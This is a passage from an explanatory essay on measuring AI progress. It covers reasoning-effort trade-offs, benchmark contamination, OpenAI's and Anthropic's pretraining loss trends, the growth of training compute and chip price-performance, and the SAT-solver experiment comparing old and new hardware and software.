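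In tests on 2026 models, longer reasoning improved some results and worsened others. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, changing the effort setting from low to high raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% on 200 questions but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) reports that telling models to reason longer made them less likely to recognise that a question had no determinate answer. They recognised this in 77.1% of trials when answering directly and 62.1% with the longest reasoning, while accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed.

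Other apparent losses may be noise. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran GPT-5.6-sol on 89 computer tasks. When they raised its effort from high to extra high, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. Sun and colleagues found that such reversals were about as common as chance would predict. Effort settings are also an imprecise way to test reasoning length, since *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that they changed it only modestly.

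A user can undo this kind of loss by choosing a lower setting, but rarely knows in advance which setting a task needs. Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort and raising it only after an answer fails a check. On all their benchmarks, this method did at least as well as always using the highest effort. It requires a reliable check, such as a test that a program must pass.

### Average gains and losses on particular tasks

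Extra compute, like a new version, can raise the average score while lowering performance on particular tasks. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found this pattern in a test of how well models work with others. High effort raised the overall scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points, but all six got worse at handling conflict because they gave in to a teammate more often.

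The claim that more compute helps is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a task and a range. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on puzzles about what is in front of or behind what. A low reasoning setting raised accuracy by 20.6 percentage points over no reasoning, and medium and high settings kept accuracy nearly perfect up to a puzzle size of 1,024. At a size of 2,048, GPT-5.4 solved 94% of the puzzles in their original wording at the high setting, but only 65% of the same puzzles in an equivalent form.

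## Stalls and false gains across the field

The frontier on a fixed test can stall, but it can't get worse. Stalls are hard to recognise because published scores can rise when nothing has improved, and one part of the work can stop improving for years while the frontier keeps rising.

### Gains that vanished in fair comparisons

Researchers usually show that a new method works by beating older ones on a shared test, but the result depends on how much effort they put into the older ones. Most methods have settings, such as the learning rate, that affect the score. Suppose two methods are equally good, and changing the settings moves the score of either by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher who tries 50 settings for the new method, keeps the best result and runs the old method only once will find the new one ahead by 2.2 points on average.

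Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, checked for such false gains in recommender systems, the programs that suggest films, songs or products. They collected 18 neural-network methods from leading conferences and could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. They then tuned much simpler methods on the same data, including one that recommends whatever people with similar tastes have liked. Six of the seven often lost to these simpler methods. The seventh clearly beat them but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

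A year later, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim reported something similar in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020). Metric learning trains a network to represent similar images by similar lists of numbers, so that a program can, for example, find other photographs of the same species of bird. Over four years, researchers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. But many had run their new method on a stronger network than the one used for the old methods, or had chosen settings by looking at the test results. Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network, the same length of list (128 numbers) and 50 rounds of automatic search for good settings, without using the test images. They trained each final version ten times to measure the effect of chance. Under these conditions the improvements were marginal at best, and a method from 2006 did about as well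 as the newest.

Both studies covered narrow fields. They found that most of the progress reported over several years was not real, though neither found that systems had got worse. Researchers had kept working and publishing rising scores throughout, which hid the stall.

### A worn-out benchmark

Testing commercial models poses a different problem, because they are trained on so much public text that it may include the test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each based on a real bug report or request from an open-source project. A model is given the report or request and the project's code, and writes a change. It passes if the changed code satisfies automatic tests that the model isn't shown. OpenAI published this version in 2024, after programmers had screened out many bad problems. It became a standard measure of coding ability, but OpenAI stopped using it in February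 2026.

One reason was contamination, meaning that models had met test problems in their training data. OpenAI found that leading models, its own and its competitors', could reproduce the original fix or specific details of some problems from memory. Suppose a model can solve 60% of unfamiliar problems but remembers the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%

and a successor that remembers more answers will score higher without being a better programmer.

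The other reason was that many of the automatic tests were faulty. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve reliably, and concluded that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might require a function name that the problem description never mentioned. That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a perfect programmer who could not guess the hidden requirements would score about 84%.

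The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, which looked like slowing progress. The slowdown may have come from the test, because there was so little room left below 84%. A model that remembered the hidden requirements could still score above 84%. The benchmark could therefore make progress look slower or faster than it was, and it would be impossible to tell which from the score alone.

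### OpenAI's pretraining record

A company can avoid some of these problems by measuring its base models' loss on private text that it keeps out of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports such measurements for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki hoped AI companies would use the measure to set shared safety standards.

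GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). The loss then changed very little for almost three years. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing the mathematical results that OpenAI became known for in 2026.

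Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Until February 2026 the loss fell by 0.022 a year. After that it fell by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast, even though they left out an unreleased model with a still lower loss. At the second rate, OpenAI's loss would fall as much in less than six months as it had in more than three years before.

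The first line makes the flat years look better than they were. It falls by about 0.07 in total, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. The second line's slope is uncertain because it rests on less than a year of data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend make the recent decline four to ten times as fast as the earlier one.

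These losses are easier to picture as probabilities. Since the loss is an average of negative logs, e^(−loss) is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the correct tokens. The geometric mean of N numbers is the Nth root of their product. It is lower than the ordinary average when the numbers differ, and one very low probability pulls it down a long way.

- GPT-3.5: e^(−0.99) ≈ 37%
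- GPT-4: e^(−0.91) ≈ 40%
- the model at 0.76: e^(−0.76) ≈ 47%

An improvement from 40% to 47% applies to every token, so its effect compounds. Over a typical passage of 100 tokens, the total log probability differs by 100 × 0.15 = 15, so the better model gives the actual text a probability about 3.3 million (e^15) times as high.

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A million tokens of this code would take up about 164 kilobytes at a loss of 0.91 and about 137 at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, which would mean an average probability of about one half.

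### Did pretraining really stall?

The one large exception to the flat years in the record is GPT-4.5, a bigger model that OpenAI released in February 2025. It had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 had 14 months later. Raschka thinks the record confirms that pretraining never plateaued and only became boring compared with reinforcement learning. On *Don't Worry About the Vase*, Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's greater size, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning.

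These views are compatible. GPT-4.5 is evidence that a larger model could still lower the loss, but the models that most people used in those years did not benefit. Pretraining stalled for those models in the sense that the loss barely moved while a rich company kept trying to lower it.

The least alarming explanation for what came next is that OpenAI caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company had spent two years failing to scale up its pretraining. In early 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, described a new base model, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than its last successful large training run had used, so it could fix its methods, apply two years of ordinary research and train several larger models in quick succession.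 gw estimates that Spud and GPT-6.2 are five or six months apart, which is enough time for another of the company's largest training runs, since such runs usually last three or four months.

gw does not claim that this is certainly true, only that other explanations should have to beat it. Some arithmetic supports it. If OpenAI went from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in the autumn of 2026, its average rate was about 0.04 a year, twice METR's earlier slope but only about a quarter of the later one. A company that had made steady progress at that average rate would have ended up in the same place without any dramatic bend. Catching up would also be temporary. Once OpenAI had used its stored-up research and computing power, the decline should slow.

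### Could the bend be a measurement artefact?

The loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 900 with the new one. A model with a loss of 0.91 per old token has a total loss of 910 for the file. An equally good model using the new tokenizer has the same total loss, but its loss per token is 910 / 900 = 1.01. It looks worse because each token contains more text and is harder to predict.

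In that case, a model that still scored 0.91 after the change would actually have improved by about 10%. An uncorrected tokenizer change could therefore have hidden some progress in the flat years. It could not have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again, this time to one with shorter tokens.

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised another possibility, that the loss may fall because the training data resemble the test more closely, even if the models predict other text no better. OpenAI measured the loss on code, and developers have trained recent models on more code. OpenAI also concedes its sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that either problem explains the shape of the record.

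A test on other companies' models supports that view. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion weights. The text was newer than any of the models' training data, and Ivanov adjusted for differences between tokenizers. Losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text rose and fell closely together, and the choice among them made little difference to the main result. If OpenAI's models behave the same way, the emphasis on code can't have produced most of the decline, but nobody outside OpenAI has repeated the measurement on its models.

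### More compute or better algorithms?

Ordinary growth in training compute should not make the loss fall faster. In pretraining, each tenfold increase in compute usually removes a similar share of the loss that is still avoidable, so the absolute improvement keeps shrinking. As an illustration, suppose that the best possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.61, because some tokens are unpredictable, and that each tenfold increase removes 29% of the rest. Starting at 0.91:

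- 10 times the compute: 0.82
- 100 times: 0.76
- 1,000 times: 0.72

If compute grew tenfold at regular intervals, the loss would fall by 0.09, then 0.06, then 0.04. For progress to speed up sevenfold, compute would have to grow much faster than before, or something else would have to change. A sudden jump in compute after two years of failed attempts would be enough, so compute may well explain part of the catching up.

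Better algorithms could produce the same fall with less compute. Brockman's description of Spud suggests that they played a part. So does a METR employee's personal opinion, quoted on Don't Worry About the Vase, that gains in compute efficiency are a very large component of the recent acceleration in AI research. How large a part algorithms played can't be determined from the published record, which gives dates but no amounts of compute. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the older ones, extra compute would be enough to explain their lower losses. If they lay below it, OpenAI must have improved its algorithms or data.

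### Help from AI

The explanation that would matter most is that AI systems now do much of the research. Catching up gives a one-time boost, but if each model speeds up work on the next, the acceleration could continue.

The main evidence comes from Anthropic and concerns general ability, not OpenAI's loss. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the findings of METR's investigation of Anthropic, which lasted several months. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, progress from October 2025 to October 2026 was about twice as fast as in the previous twelve months. METR thought that several factors may have started the acceleration, but that AI automation was probably by far the main reason it was continuing.

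Outsiders cannot check that judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The investigators add that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, estimated how much help it would take to double the pace. Suppose training compute and better methods had each contributed one unit to the growth of effective compute, and training compute keeps growing as before. To raise the total from two units to four, better methods would have to contribute three units instead of one.

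Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. If compute for experiments does not grow any faster, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra estimates four to nine times as much labour for the start of the acceleration, and perhaps ten times by now, because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

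Anthropic's employees informally report that the company's internal models multiply their work by about 12. The agreement is striking but not strong evidence, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and the calculation has a wide margin of error. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling. If hiring or another factor caused part of it, less help from AI is required to explain the rest.

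### Anthropic's own curve

On 30 November Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its losses too, and the company's chief science officer did so on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

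Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. METR attributes part of the difference to the earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat (Techkoll reports both observations). This is consistent with OpenAI catching up after a problem of its own. But if Anthropic did speed up, OpenAI's failed training runs cannot fully explain the faster progress. Both companies may have gained from something else, such as more compute, better methods or help from AI.

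The two companies' numbers are not directly comparable because each company measured the loss on its own text. Suppose a model predicts half the tokens in one text with certainty, such as closing brackets in code, and gives the other correct tokens a probability of 0.2. Since −ln 0.2 is 1.61, its loss is 0.5 × 1.61 = 0.80. If only a quarter of the tokens in a second text are certain, the same model has a loss of 0.75 × 1.61 = 1.21, even though it has not become worse. Different tokenizers also make the losses harder to compare.

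Even on the same text, loss can be a misleading measure of what a model can do. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z because it assigns zero probability to every token containing it. The negative log of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite, even though it could otherwise be excellent at programming.

### Why ability rose while the loss stood still

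OpenAI's models became far more capable while their loss hardly changed. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, GPT-4 has 126.2 and GPT-5.2 has 153.3. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had about the same loss but are 21 points apart. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149, and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

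Loss does not measure this progress because it is calculated for the base model, before any later training and without letting the model write out its reasoning before it predicts. According to Kaplan, large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic also greatly increased ability but hardly changed the loss.

Ivanov estimated how much open-weight models had gained in this way. A formula that used only a base model's loss and the finished model's release date accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the open-weight frontier (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' closed models.

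One source of progress can therefore stall while the best systems keep improving. This partly supports premise 3 of the no-regression argument, because the industry had other ways to use its growing resources when pretraining at OpenAI stopped improving. But those resources did not prevent the stall. Progress continued because a second method, reinforcement learning for reasoning, became productive at about the right time, and the premise does not guarantee that this will happen again.

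### Capability trends bend at other times

The ECI also sped up, but more than a year before OpenAI's loss did. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, whereas models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. The scores show no comparable change in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss was falling about seven times as fast as before. The record ECI score rose by 12.4 points in the year to December 2025 and by 7.4 points in the next six months, a change from about 13 points a year to 15.

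METR proposed an explanation on 5 December 2026, in a research note that it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models differ in how well they predict each token and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Benchmarks in the ECI let models write as much as they need, so an improvement in either raises the score. OpenAI's models may have gained mainly from writing more before answering in 2024 and 2025, and more from better prediction in 2026. The ECI score could then have risen fairly steadily while the loss stayed flat and then dropped.

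This explanation works only if the gains from longer answers slowed at about the time pretraining sped up. That could happen if the company moved people and computing power from longer answers to pretraining, but METR offers the idea only as a possibility.

The index may also smooth out real changes. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) suggests that capability scores may tend to form straight lines because researchers design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do. The size of a point on the ECI also depends on the statistical model behind it, so a doubling in points per year does not necessarily mean that ability is growing twice as fast.

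Even the 2024 acceleration does not appear on every measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures and found that one, based on unusual machine-learning problems, fitted a single straight line best. In that test, a model has only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, which may be why the acceleration is missing. Epoch AI also warns that longer reasoning, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more compute at answer time arrived within the same few months, so the date of the acceleration is not enough to separate their effects.

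The bends also come at different times for different companies, which complicates the case that AI assistance caused them. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still growing in late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the acceleration of 2024 was OpenAI's rather than the whole field's. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025. Each company's rate roughly doubled once. The frontier is not advancing at four times its original rate, as it would be if AI assistance had doubled the whole field's pace on top of the earlier doubling.

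On this view, Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling in 2024 to AI assistants, which were not good enough then, so they need not explain a similar doubling at Anthropic. But METR's investigators saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not see.

Epoch AI's public scores match nostalgebraist's timing. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by 13.5 points a year. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose at a rate of 23 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. The faster rate depends on two models' scores, each uncertain by several points.

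METR's chart of Anthropic's index can be read in several other ways. dprkay redrew it with different trend lines, and the data fitted quite well with a sudden jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. The whole pattern could also be noise, given the wide error bars. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring as a cause, and one of them considered it the biggest.

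More data should help distinguish these explanations. If Anthropic's acceleration came from reasoning training that arrived late, its scores should continue along the new, steeper line, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is speeding up the research and each model helps more than the last, the line should bend upwards again.

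## Faster chips, more chips and old programs on new machines

Extra training compute may explain part of the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026, and premise 3 of the no-regression argument assumes that compute will keep growing. Chip speed is only one of the four factors behind it:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × running time

Peak speed is the most operations per second that a chip could do under ideal conditions. Chips in a real training run do fewer, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, which is about what Nvidia's H100 can do with 16-bit numbers. If they achieve 40% of that peak for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they perform

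100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations

Training Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI, took about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations. The same chips would need about 145 days for a run of that size.

### Dividing up the growth

Because the four factors multiply, subtraction can't show how much each one contributed. If chips become twice as fast and a company uses three times as many, its compute rises from 1 unit to 6. Faster chips alone would have added 1 unit and extra chips alone 2, which leaves 2 of the 5 added units unexplained. Logarithms avoid this problem by turning products into sums: ln 2 + ln 3 = ln 6, or 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79. Measured this way, faster chips account for 39% of the growth and extra chips for 61%, regardless of which change came first.

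The same method works for real training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. An older estimate of chip speed, repeated by the electronics site ALLPCB, is that it doubles every 2.3 years, or grows 1.35-fold a year. Speed would then account for

ln 1.35 / ln 5 = 0.30 / 1.61 ≈ 19%

of the growth in compute. Epoch AI has a higher estimate of the growth in chip speed, 1.41-fold a year, which raises the share to 21%. It comes from a breakdown of the training runs behind leading models of all kinds since 2018. The shares below are each factor's logarithm divided by the sum of all three, and don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

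| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.41-fold | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 41% |
| Running time | 1.53-fold | 33% |

The breakdown is approximate. The three rates multiply to about 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's direct estimate for the same models is 4.2-fold, because some models lack data on some factors. The share of peak speed achieved may also have risen by about 10% a year, but only 22 models had usable figures and the true change could be zero. The number of chips mattered somewhat more when Epoch AI looked at the five largest models of each period instead of the ten largest.

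Faster chips still matter, even though their share is about a quarter. At the rates in the table, training compute grows about 640-fold in five years. If chips didn't get faster and the other two factors grew at the same rates, it would grow about 116-fold.

Longer runs cannot keep supplying a third of the growth. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, and expects the largest runs to reach that limit around 2027, give or take two years. A simple model shows why such a limit exists. A company that starts later can use newer chips, more of them, and better methods. Suppose these advances multiply the useful work it can do per month by 3.8 each year, but it cannot add them to a run that has already begun. If the model has to be ready by a fixed date, a run lasting t years does an amount of work proportional to t / 3.8^t:

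- 3 months: 0.18
- 9 months: 0.28
- 18 months: 0.20

The best length for a training run is 1 / ln 3.8 years, or nine months. OpenAI may still have room to train for longer, if gw is right that its largest runs usually take three or four months. Once runs stop getting longer, a developer would need to increase its number of chips 2.6-fold a year, instead of 1.7-fold, to keep compute growing at the same rate.

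### The supply of chips in 2026

The supply of AI chips is still growing fast, though more slowly than in 2023. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Sales may also have dipped between two generations of chips, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

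To add up different kinds of chip, Epoch AI converts them to "H100-equivalents". Google's TPUv7, for example, can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s. This total can rise because there are more chips or because the chips are better. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power grew even more, doubling, because a larger share of them were powerful models. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of the doubling came from the number of chips and 28% from their average speed.

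The biggest data centres are so powerful because they have so many chips. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest that Epoch AI knows of, has an estimated capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A training run that used all of it for 100 days at 40% utilisation, as in the first example, would take about 5 × 10^27 operations, ten times as many as Grok 4's. Epoch AI calculates that even the original Colossus could have repeated the two-week training run of GPT-3, a model from 2020, in less than two hours.

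### What the money buys

Counting chips can be misleading, because a new chip is often bigger and more expensive than the one it replaces. A buyer with a fixed budget cares about price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's P100, launched in 2016, with Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025. The GB300 has about 200 times the performance but costs about 5.5 times as much after adjusting for inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. That is an improvement of 49% a year over nine years.

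Epoch AI finds that the price-performance of all the AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 improved at the same rate, 49% a year, with an uncertainty range from 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, it doubles every 1.7 years. Until mid-2024 it improved by only about 6% a year, then it roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. A company that forecast future progress from either period alone would have been badly wrong.

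Prices reflect profit margins as well as technology. Epoch AI's figures give Google's TPU v6e about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but they compare what Google pays its manufacturing partners for a TPU with a GB300 price that includes Nvidia's large margin. An outside customer would probably pay more for the TPU than Google does. If competition forced Nvidia to halve its prices, its chips would offer twice the performance per dollar without being any faster.

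The training hardware that a company can afford depends on two things:

number of chips × speed of each = money spent × performance per dollar

An Epoch AI newsletter reports that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while the cost of acquiring them doubled every 13 months. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending therefore accounts for 9/13, or 69%, of the growth in performance, and better price-performance accounts for the other 31%.

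Developers' budgets have grown even faster. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Both companies spent some of this money on serving customers rather than on training.

Growth in training compute therefore depends much more on the economy than on chip engineering. Compute is growing fivefold a year, which means it doubles about every five months. With a flat budget and training runs of constant length, it would double only every 1.7 years, the rate at which price-performance doubles. Developers can postpone a slowdown by taking a larger share of the world's chips, because, as Epoch AI points out, most AI compute probably goes to other uses. After that, the whole industry would have to build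 faster. It already invests close to $1 trillion a year, so Epoch AI thinks this would require dramatic economic changes.

### Why speed is not one number

Peak speed is how fast a chip can do arithmetic, but the chip also has to fetch the numbers it works on from memory. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can read per second. A model generates an answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the weights involved.

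Suppose a model has 100 billion 8-bit weights, which take up 100 gigabytes, and runs on a chip that can read 4,000 gigabytes per second from memory and do 2 × 10^15 operations per second. With a single user, reading the weights takes 25 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic, at two operations per weight, takes 0.1 milliseconds. The chip's arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would make no noticeable difference.

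A company can use the chip more efficiently by answering many users at once, because the chip then reads the weights once for all of them. But the chip also has to store intermediate results for every token in each conversation. If these take up 1 gigabyte per user, 100 users need another 100 gigabytes. The chip must read those too, so each step takes 50 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 10. Doubling the memory bandwidth would make this service twice as fast, while doubling the arithmetic speed would still make almost no difference.

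AI agents make the memory problem worse because they work through many steps and keep a record of them. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that these long sessions can fill a chip's fast memory, so the system has to move some stored results to slower memory or even to disk. Training depends less on memory bandwidth because the chips process many tokens together and use each weight many times after reading it. But it depends heavily on the connections between chips, since thousands of them have to share their results.

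This helps to explain why the capacity to run agents has grown faster than computing power. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agent work per unit of computing power must therefore have risen by about 77%. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as their arithmetic. Newer systems evidently improved more in memory and communication than their peak speeds suggest.

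Memory had lagged behind arithmetic speed for years. According to the older figures that ALLPCB repeats, memory bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years and arithmetic speed every 2.3. At those rates, arithmetic would become 16 times as fast in 9.2 years, but bandwidth would rise less than fivefold. Tasks limited by memory bandwidth would therefore speed up by much less than 16-fold.

Peak speed also depends on the precision of the numbers. A 16-bit number takes half as much memory as a 32-bit one, so the chip can read twice as many per second. The saving in arithmetic can be larger. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes 64 small multiplications, while multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. Chips save work in a similar way with shorter numbers, and many have special circuits for multiplying large blocks of them. Based on limited data, ALLPCB gives a speed-up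 of roughly ten times for 16-bit arithmetic on such circuits compared with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI's price-performance figures leave out some of the gain from using fewer bits per number, because Epoch multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that can do 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers or 2 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers gets the same score for both, even though a developer who switches from 16 to 8 bits can do twice as many operations per second.

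Lower precision is also hard to classify as hardware or software progress, because engineers have to build the circuits and researchers have to find ways to train models that tolerate the rounding. New number formats took three to four years to come into wide use, according to the same Epoch AI newsletter. A chip can therefore have a high peak speed for years before most programs benefit from it.

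### Old programs on new computers

Better programs can do more with the same hardware. A direct way to compare progress in programs with progress in hardware is to run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) did this for the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. The program has to find values that meet all the conditions or prove that no such values exist. For example, "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or C" all hold if A and C are true. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 combinations, far too many to try one by one.

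The old programs dated from 1996 to 2003 and the new ones from 2016 to 2019, with three in each team. The old computer had a Pentium III processor from 1999, running at 467 megahertz, and the new one had Intel Xeon processors and dated from 2019. Each program had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. On average, the programs solved:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old programs | 53 | 80 |
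| New programs | 94 | 191 |

New programs on the old computer beat old programs on the new one by 94 solved problems to 80. When Fichte and colleagues counted every problem solved by at least one program in each team, the teams tied at 124. They concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

From a baseline of 53 problems, the new computer alone added 27 and the new programs alone added 41, but together they added 138. The split of credit between hardware and software therefore depends on which is counted first. Counting the computer first gives hardware 27 and software 111, while counting the programs first gives hardware 97 and software 41. Using logarithms doesn't remove this dependence, because the new computer multiplied the old programs' score by 1.5 and the new programs' score by 2.0.

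A faster computer may help little if the algorithm is weak. If every extra variable doubles the work, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more variables in the same time, since 2^10 is 1,024. If a better method makes the work grow by only 10% per variable, the same speedup allows about 72 more.

Fichte and colleagues also tested programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who implemented methods from several periods in the same style and without hardware-specific tricks. The oldest method sets a variable to true or false, works out what follows, and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. It solved six problems on the 1999 computer and four on the 2019 one. A later method also works out which choices caused the contradiction and adds a condition to avoid repeating them. For example, if making A true and D false led to a contradiction, it adds "not A or D". This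 method solved 31 problems on the 1999 computer and 98 on the 2019 one.

But faster hardware could also make an old method useful. When a program simplified each problem first, Knuth's oldest method solved four problems on the old computer and 45 on the new one. The later method had solved fewer than 45 on the old computer.

The new programs' results also depended partly on the new hardware. MapleSat19, which won a SAT competition in 2019, solved 195 problems on the 2019 computer, more than any other program. On the 1999 computer it solved only 77, fewer than the 93 that the best old program solved on the 2019 computer. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern machines. If so, some of the apparent improvement in software is a better fit to current hardware and helps much less on other machines.

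Several choices in the experiment limited what the new computer could do. Fichte and colleagues used only programs that do one thing at a time, because the old hardware could not do much in parallel. They limited memory to 512 megabytes per problem, although the new computer had 128 gigabytes. Raising the limit to 1 gigabyte for a few programs made very little difference. They also rejected recent competition problems, some of which were too large for the old computer. However, they compiled the old programs with modern software, which gave those programs some help.

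The number of problems solved is also a crude measure of speed. A program that solves a problem in one second gets the same credit as one that takes 14 minutes, and a program that would have finished in 16 minutes gets none. The scores therefore can't show how many times faster the new programs are.

### What SAT can show about machine learning

The SAT experiment is good evidence that 20 years of better algorithms can help about as much as 20 years of better hardware. It doesn't give a reliable ratio for machine learning, where hardware has improved in other ways. The clock speed of the test computers rose only about sixfold from 1999 to 2019, although the newer processor also does more work per tick. AI chips gained most of their speed by doing many operations in parallel, and the experiment excluded parallel processing. It also used one computer at a time, so it could not measure the effect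 of buying more computers, which is the largest factor in the growth of training compute.

Nobody could carry out the same swap with today's largest models. A computer running at a billion operations per second would need about 16 billion years for the 5 × 10^26 operations in Grok 4's training run. The 1999 computer also had only 1.5 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the weights of a model like the one in the memory example, let alone train it. Better hardware was necessary for such models, however much the algorithms contributed.

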